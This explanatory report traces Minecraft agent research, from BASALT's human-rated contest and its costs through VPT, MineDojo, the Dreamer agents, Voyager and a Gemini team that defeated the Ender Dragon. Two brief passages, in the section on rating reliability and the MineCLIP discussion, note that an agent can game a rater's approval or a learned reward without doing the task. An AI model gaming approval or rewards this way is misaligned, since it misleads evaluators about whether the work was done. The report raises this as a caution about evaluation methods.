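| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
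| Pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

The scores cannot be compared with those from 2021, because they depend on which agents were in the pool.

GoUp, a team from the Chinese company NetEase, won by combining machine learning with scripts. Its agent used VPT to walk around and networks trained on hand-labelled images to find caves, animals and flat ground. Scripts controlled much of its other behaviour, including house building, for which it ran hard-coded sequences for the pillars, walls and doors. No other team scored above 0.04 on the house-building task.

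UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps. The voggite team improved on behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare actions. It also treated some actions as signals to change behaviour, so an agent that had poured its water would start climbing down to take the picture.

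KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method much closer to the contest's purpose. People compared videos of the agent during training, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent combined this reward with imitation. The agent scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline. Another team, KABasalt, also worked on learning from preferences and scored −0.38. Both teams won research prizes, which the organisers had created for promising ideas that did not rank at the top.

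Under the contest's conditions, hand-written knowledge was a better way to win than learning from preferences, even though the organisers had chosen the tasks to encourage learning from feedback. The results do not rule out learning from preferences in Minecraft. KABasalt, for instance, spent much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together.

### What did the ratings cost, and how reliable were they?

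The organisers released the 2022 data as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues described in *BEDD* (2023). It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, about 361 hours in total, and 3,049 comparisons between players, made by 65 raters. The raters also answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human, and explained each choice in writing. A researcher with a new agent can compare it with the 17 players already rated, without paying to repeat the old comparisons.

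The raters' detailed answers contain information that a pass-or-fail test would not record. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate, but raters gave it worse marks for the location and the picture.

Human judgment was expensive. The 2021 proposal had estimated about $100 per submission, but the 2022 evaluation cost $14,849.16, according to the appendix to *BEDD* (2023). That comes to roughly $870 for each of the 17 players, or about $4.87 per usable comparison. The cost was high partly because the organisers paid for 15 minutes per answer, while raters took about 5.

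Reliability was the other concern. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues expected raters to vary, so they planned to show them example videos first and collect enough comparisons to compensate. That did not fully work in 2021, when raters called a draw 80 percent of the time. For 2022, the organisers replaced a small group of contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who had to pass a Minecraft quiz. Draws fell to between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the task. Agents had improved, but Milani and colleagues noted that the change of raters might also explain the drop. They discarded 417 answers, about 12 percent of the total, mostly because the written explanations were copied or irrelevant.

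Raters might also care about the wrong things. Shah and colleagues did not consider this a major problem for the contest, because entrants were supposed to satisfy the raters even if the organisers disagreed with them. That is reasonable for a competition but less convincing for their larger purpose. An agent that looks good in a short video may not have done what its user wanted, and an agent can game a rater's approval just as it can game a score. Shah and colleagues accepted that real applications would need evidence that ratings match real-world value.

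### Later evaluations

Later researchers have used BASALT's tasks and recordings, sometimes for purposes unrelated to agents. A thesis, *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), examined why the VPT baseline struggled with the waterfall, pen and house tasks, and attributed its trouble with long-term plans to its short window of past observations. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) used the 5,466 cave recordings to test a data compression method.

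The rules in *BEDD* require human raters for final results, but Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used fixed criteria instead in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. They tested Mirror, an agent that generates a short video of what should happen next and learns through its own play which actions make it happen. It was not trained on any recorded human actions. In the 11 test worlds from 2022, Mirror found a cave 82 percent of the time and made a waterfall 36 percent of the time, compared with 95 and 100 percent for people. Neither Mirror nor any other learned agent in the comparison completed the pen or the house.

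Fixed criteria make results easier to obtain and compare, but they change the task. Ryu and colleagues counted a waterfall as a success if the agent placed the water and was facing the waterfall at the end, whether or not it was beautiful. On the house task, GoUp's scripted agent succeeded 91 percent of the time, close to the 100 percent for humans. BASALT's raters had seen a much larger gap, giving GoUp 1.11 and the two people 2.28 and 2.34. The small number of worlds is another limitation, since one more success in 11 raises the success rate by 9 percentage points.

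Milani and colleagues hoped that others would use the BEDD comparisons to develop automatic judges, which would give researchers quick feedback between human evaluations. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build an automatic judge for a separate set of 3,452 Minecraft tasks. The model first writes criteria for the task and then scores frames from a video against them. Its assessments agreed with human ratings 91.5 percent of the time, and in a test on 30 samples it was 8.1 times as cost-effective as people. GPT-4o did worse when it scored videos without first writing criteria.

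Other benchmarks evaluate what language models build in Minecraft. On MC-Bench, a website created by the high school student Adi Singh, models write code to build structures, and visitors vote for the structure they prefer before learning which model made it, according to Digital Watch's *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests*. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 723 building instructions, which experts wrote so that a program, rather than people, can check the result.

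## What did later Minecraft agents take from MineRL?

Later Minecraft agents made more use of MineRL's software and its diamond task than of its recordings. OpenAI built its Video PreTraining (VPT) agent partly on MineRL's code, and NVIDIA extended the same code into MineDojo, a collection of thousands of tasks. DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind, learned to get diamonds in a modified copy of MineRL, and its successor Dreamer 4 learned from OpenAI's recordings. Most agents run by language models made little direct use of MineRL. Voyager (2023) is linked to it indirectly, and the only link for the four Gemini 4 agents that beat the game in 2026 is a citation.

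| System | Minecraft software | Human play used | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (2022) | Hybrid of MineRL and MCP-Reborn | Paid players and web video | Diamond pickaxe |
| MineDojo (2022) | Extended MineRL | YouTube videos | Thousands, including ObtainDiamond |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Modified MineRL 0.4.4 | None | ObtainDiamond with changed rewards |
| Voyager (2023) | MineDojo and Mineflayer | None | Discovering as much as possible |
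| Dreamer 4 (2025) | VPT's test protocol | VPT's paid players | Diamond |
| Gemini 4 team (2026) | Ordinary server and Mineflayer | None | Defeating the Ender Dragon |

### VPT: learning from video that has no actions

People have posted an enormous amount of Minecraft play online, but the videos do not record the player's key presses, which behavioural cloning needs. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained one model to label the videos with these actions so that another could learn from them.

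For Video PreTraining, OpenAI paid players $20 an hour to play Minecraft while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse. It used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which works out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. For example, if a menu opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed the key that opens it. This is much easier than behavioral cloning, where a model has to predict a person's next action from past frames alone. On recordings it had not seen, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6 percent of key presses right.

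The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video and cut it to about 70,000 by removing clips with webcam overlays, logos or other game modes. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video, and the team trained an agent to imitate it. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The agent could chop trees and make planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

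Two further rounds of training improved the agent. In the first, it imitated about 3,000 hours of video in which players start a new world. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent lost skills from the video training before it got far enough in the game to need them.

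The final agent collected diamonds in almost 20 percent of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Paid players with the same goal collected diamonds in 15 percent and made the pickaxe in 12 percent. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. Getting one log with ordinary controls requires holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row, which an agent pressing buttons at random will almost never do.

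This result strongly supports Guss's argument that human examples help an agent explore, but it did not meet his other aim of training agents with few frames. The reinforcement learning alone took about 14 billion frames, or 1,750 times the limit in MineRL Diamond. The recordings cost less. OpenAI spent about $160,000 on paid players over the whole project, and Baker and colleagues estimated that $2,000 of labelled play would have been enough for most of their results.

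VPT's game environment combined MineRL with MCP-Reborn, a package for modifying Minecraft. Observations and actions were similar to MineRL's, but the agent had to craft items as a person does, by dragging them around a menu with the mouse. In MineRL at the time, an agent could craft an item with a single command. That difference probably made MineRL-v0 a poor source of training data for VPT, and the team recorded its own data.

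MineRL's co-creator Brandon Houghton was one of VPT's nine authors, but Guss was not. Houghton may well have brought the MineRL code into the project, but Baker and colleagues did not specify who did what. OpenAI released the recordings, the trained models and the environment.

VPT had no way of taking instructions, apart from some early experiments with video captions. Pantograph, a robotics company, addressed this with Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes its goal as an image. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes how Pantograph trained it on ordinary videos, treating a later frame as the goal of the earlier part, whatever the player had been trying to do. A model can learn from this to estimate how likely a situation is to lead to a given goal, and what a player pursuing that goal would see next. Pantograph then used a smaller set of recordings with actions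 to teach the model which keys to press, whereas VPT used its labelled play at the start, to label the videos. Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects and build structures that match a picture. Its training resembles VPT's, but that is not evidence that Pantograph drew on MineRL.

### MineDojo: more tasks on the same code

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, built directly on MineRL's code. They gave all tasks the same observations and actions, whereas MineRL had tailored these to each task. They also made worlds easier to set up. MineRL natively supported only the Overworld, the dimension where players start, and they added support for the game's other two dimensions, the Nether and the End.

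MineDojo has 1,581 tasks that a program can check, such as surviving for a number of days or fighting a certain monster. ObtainDiamond is one of them. Another 1,560 are creative tasks with no simple test of success, such as building a haunted house. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3.

They described the whole set as two orders of magnitude larger than earlier benchmarks such as MineRL's. The count exaggerates the difference, since many of the checkable tasks come from templates that vary the terrain, the starting items or the quantity required. BASALT's four tasks also came with human demonstrations and human judges, which would be very expensive to provide for 1,560 tasks.

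Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, along with wiki pages and Reddit posts that they did not use in their experiments. They trained a model called MineCLIP on the videos and the words spoken in them. Given a written goal and 16 frames of play, MineCLIP scores how well the two match. The agent receives this score as its reward, so nobody has to write a reward function for each task.

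Training agents with MineCLIP worked well on some tasks and badly on others. These agents hunted a cow successfully in 83.5 percent of attempts, against 48.3 percent for agents trained with a hand-written reward. They sheared a sheep in only 12.1 percent of attempts, against 52.3 percent with the hand-written reward. On creative tasks such as digging a hole, the 91.6 percent success rate is weaker evidence because Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to measure success. An agent could have learned to score well on MineCLIP without doing the task. However, they found that MineCLIP's ratings agreed well with people's judgments on the tasks they checked.

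### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4: practising in imagination

DreamerV3, by contrast, used no human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, that to their knowledge it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons.

The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, including any reward. It then practises inside these predictions, which lets it learn more from each step it takes in the real game. One network chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward they will eventually bring. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing the real game and uses the new experience to improve the world model.

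The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the Minecraft experiment in detail. The researchers trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, equivalent to about 58 days of continuous play. Each run took about nine days on a single graphics processor. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, while three other algorithms never did. By the end of training, however, the agents got a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

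MineRL's competition environment was the basis for the experiment, and the agent got its rewards for the same 12 items. Hafner and colleagues made several changes, however:

- MineRL ended an episode when the agent broke diamond ore, often before the agent had picked up the diamond and earned the reward. They removed this rule.
- They doubled the length of an episode to 30 minutes.
- They kept the jump key pressed for a fifth of a second, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
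- They changed how blocks break, so that the agent did not have to hold down the attack key for as long. They took this setting from a 2021 paper that Guss co-wrote.
- They gave one point for each item instead of the steeply rising rewards of the contest.

The first and third changes corrected faults that the researchers had found by playing the game themselves. The block-breaking change did more to make the task easier, because an untrained agent cannot hold a key down. Crafting still took a single command. DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, 12.5 times the contest's limit, but it did not use human recordings, which contest entrants were allowed to use.

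Dreamer 4 reversed these conditions by using human recordings but no practice in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players. The agent learned to imitate the useful parts of those recordings and then practised entirely inside the world model. This restriction interested the researchers because a half-trained robot can do damage if it learns by trial and error in the real world.

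The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and got a diamond in 0.7 percent. The researchers prompted the agent with a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks, so it did not have to work out the order of steps itself.

In a separate test of the world model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best rival model. The tested model could use only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and inventory items sometimes changed for no reason.

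Hafner and colleagues reported that Dreamer 4 far outperformed the version of VPT trained only by imitation, while using 100 times less data. That ratio seems to be based on all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. OpenAI trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

### Which diamond results can be compared?

Four agents that got diamonds did so under very different conditions. WinOrGoHome is the winner of the 2021 contest's introductory track.

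| Agent | Practice in the game | Main help | Episode | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 2.5 billion frames | Hand-designed actions and rewards | 15 min | 21% |
| VPT | 14 billion frames | Human video | 10 min | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million frames | Simpler crafting and block breaking | 30 min | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | None | Human recordings, list of subtasks | 60 min | 0.7% |

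The methods cannot be ranked by the percentages in the last column. Dreamer 4's 0.7 percent may be a more impressive result than WinOrGoHome's 21 percent, because its agent had to operate the menus with a mouse and never practised in the game.

In *BEDD*, the paper on BASALT's 2022 data, Milani and colleagues complained that many researchers had claimed to solve ObtainDiamond after making it easier. Some had given their agents the full state of the game instead of images. Others had built in human knowledge through the choice of actions, or simplified how the game worked. Baker and colleagues made a similar point about two earlier methods, which obtained diamonds about 0.1 percent of the time but with simplified actions.

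Milani and colleagues did not name the researchers they were criticizing, but asked researchers to state such changes clearly and apply them to every method in a comparison. DreamerV3's creators changed the actions and the way the game worked, but they explained the changes and ran the competing algorithms on the same task. Its 0.4 percent is still difficult to compare with figures from other papers. For BASALT, Milani and colleagues went further and prohibited any modification of the environment. They also added a scored task, obtaining a diamond shovel, which requires one more crafting step than ObtainDiamond.

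### Voyager: writing programs instead of pressing keys

Voyager avoids most of these difficulties because it never looks at the screen. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had the language model GPT-4 write programs that control the player through Mineflayer, an open-source library with commands for actions such as moving and digging. The system has three parts:

- A curriculum. GPT-4 receives a description of the player's situation and past successes and failures, and proposes a next task that is new but not too hard.
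- A skill library. When a program works, the system stores it with a description. For each new task it retrieves the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 can reuse as parts of a longer one.
- Self-correction. After each attempt, GPT-4 receives any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a note that it needs two more planks. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and suggests improvements. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.

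Voyager learns by accumulating programs in a skill library, without changing GPT-4. In 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model systems. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. A version without the skill library also made iron tools in all three runs but never a diamond tool. Three runs is a small sample. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the competing systems from text tasks to Minecraft, so the comparison is better evidence about Voyager's design than about the best that other systems could have done.

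Wang and colleagues built Voyager's environment on MineDojo, which builds on MineRL. This is Voyager's only connection to Guss's software. Voyager used none of MineRL's recordings, and Wang and colleagues chose not to compare it with agents that play from pixels because the controls were too different.

### Gemini 4: beating the Ender Dragon

Minecraft has no required goal, but players generally regard defeating the Ender Dragon as completing the game. Fan and colleagues made this one of MineDojo's most ambitious challenges. To reach the dragon, a player has to collect materials in the Nether, find an underground stronghold, and open the portal there to the End.

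In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google DeepMind's coding agent this one goal. Each agent controlled a player by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer and reading the text that came back. The agents could talk through the game's chat and share notes. The researchers assigned no roles and supplied no strategy, and no tools made for the game except Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin.

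The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The agents divided up the work in the first 15 minutes. One of them threw two Eyes of Ender from different places to find the stronghold. These items fly towards the stronghold, so the agent recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room.

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, about half the run. The dragon kept returning to full health until one agent pointed out that crystals on top of tall pillars were healing it. The agents then stacked dirt to climb beside the pillars and destroyed all ten crystals by hand. The model usage up to the win would cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices.

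Two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon a few weeks earlier. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on the game's Peaceful setting. Faldor and colleagues said their run differed because its world was random and the agents wrote every program themselves. They described a single run on Easy difficulty, so it is unclear how often the same team of agents would succeed. Gemini also knew a lot about Minecraft from its training data.

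### What do commands make easier?

Mineflayer handles much of the work that MineRL left to the agent. A program can ask for the exact position of every nearby block, including ore hidden behind solid rock. With the plugin, it can make the player walk somewhere without working out the route. Gemini's agents could read the number of the dragon's current behaviour phase, which human players cannot see. An agent that plays from pixels has to recognise the ore, steer towards it and hold down the correct button for long enough, and it can fail at any of these steps. Faldor and colleagues acknowledged that playing from pixels remains much harder.

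Mineflayer's commands do not supply a plan, however. The Gemini agents still had to decide what to do next, remember their progress for more than a day, and recover from hundreds of deaths. Their run is good evidence about long-term planning and teamwork, but very little evidence about seeing or motor control. ObtainDiamond tested planning, seeing and motor control together, so a failure could come from any of them. The Gemini team had diamonds within two hours, which suggests that planning was no longer the hard part of the diamond task for a language model that knew the game.

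Researchers who work on control from pixels still use MineRL's tasks. In 2026, for example, Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror on BASALT.
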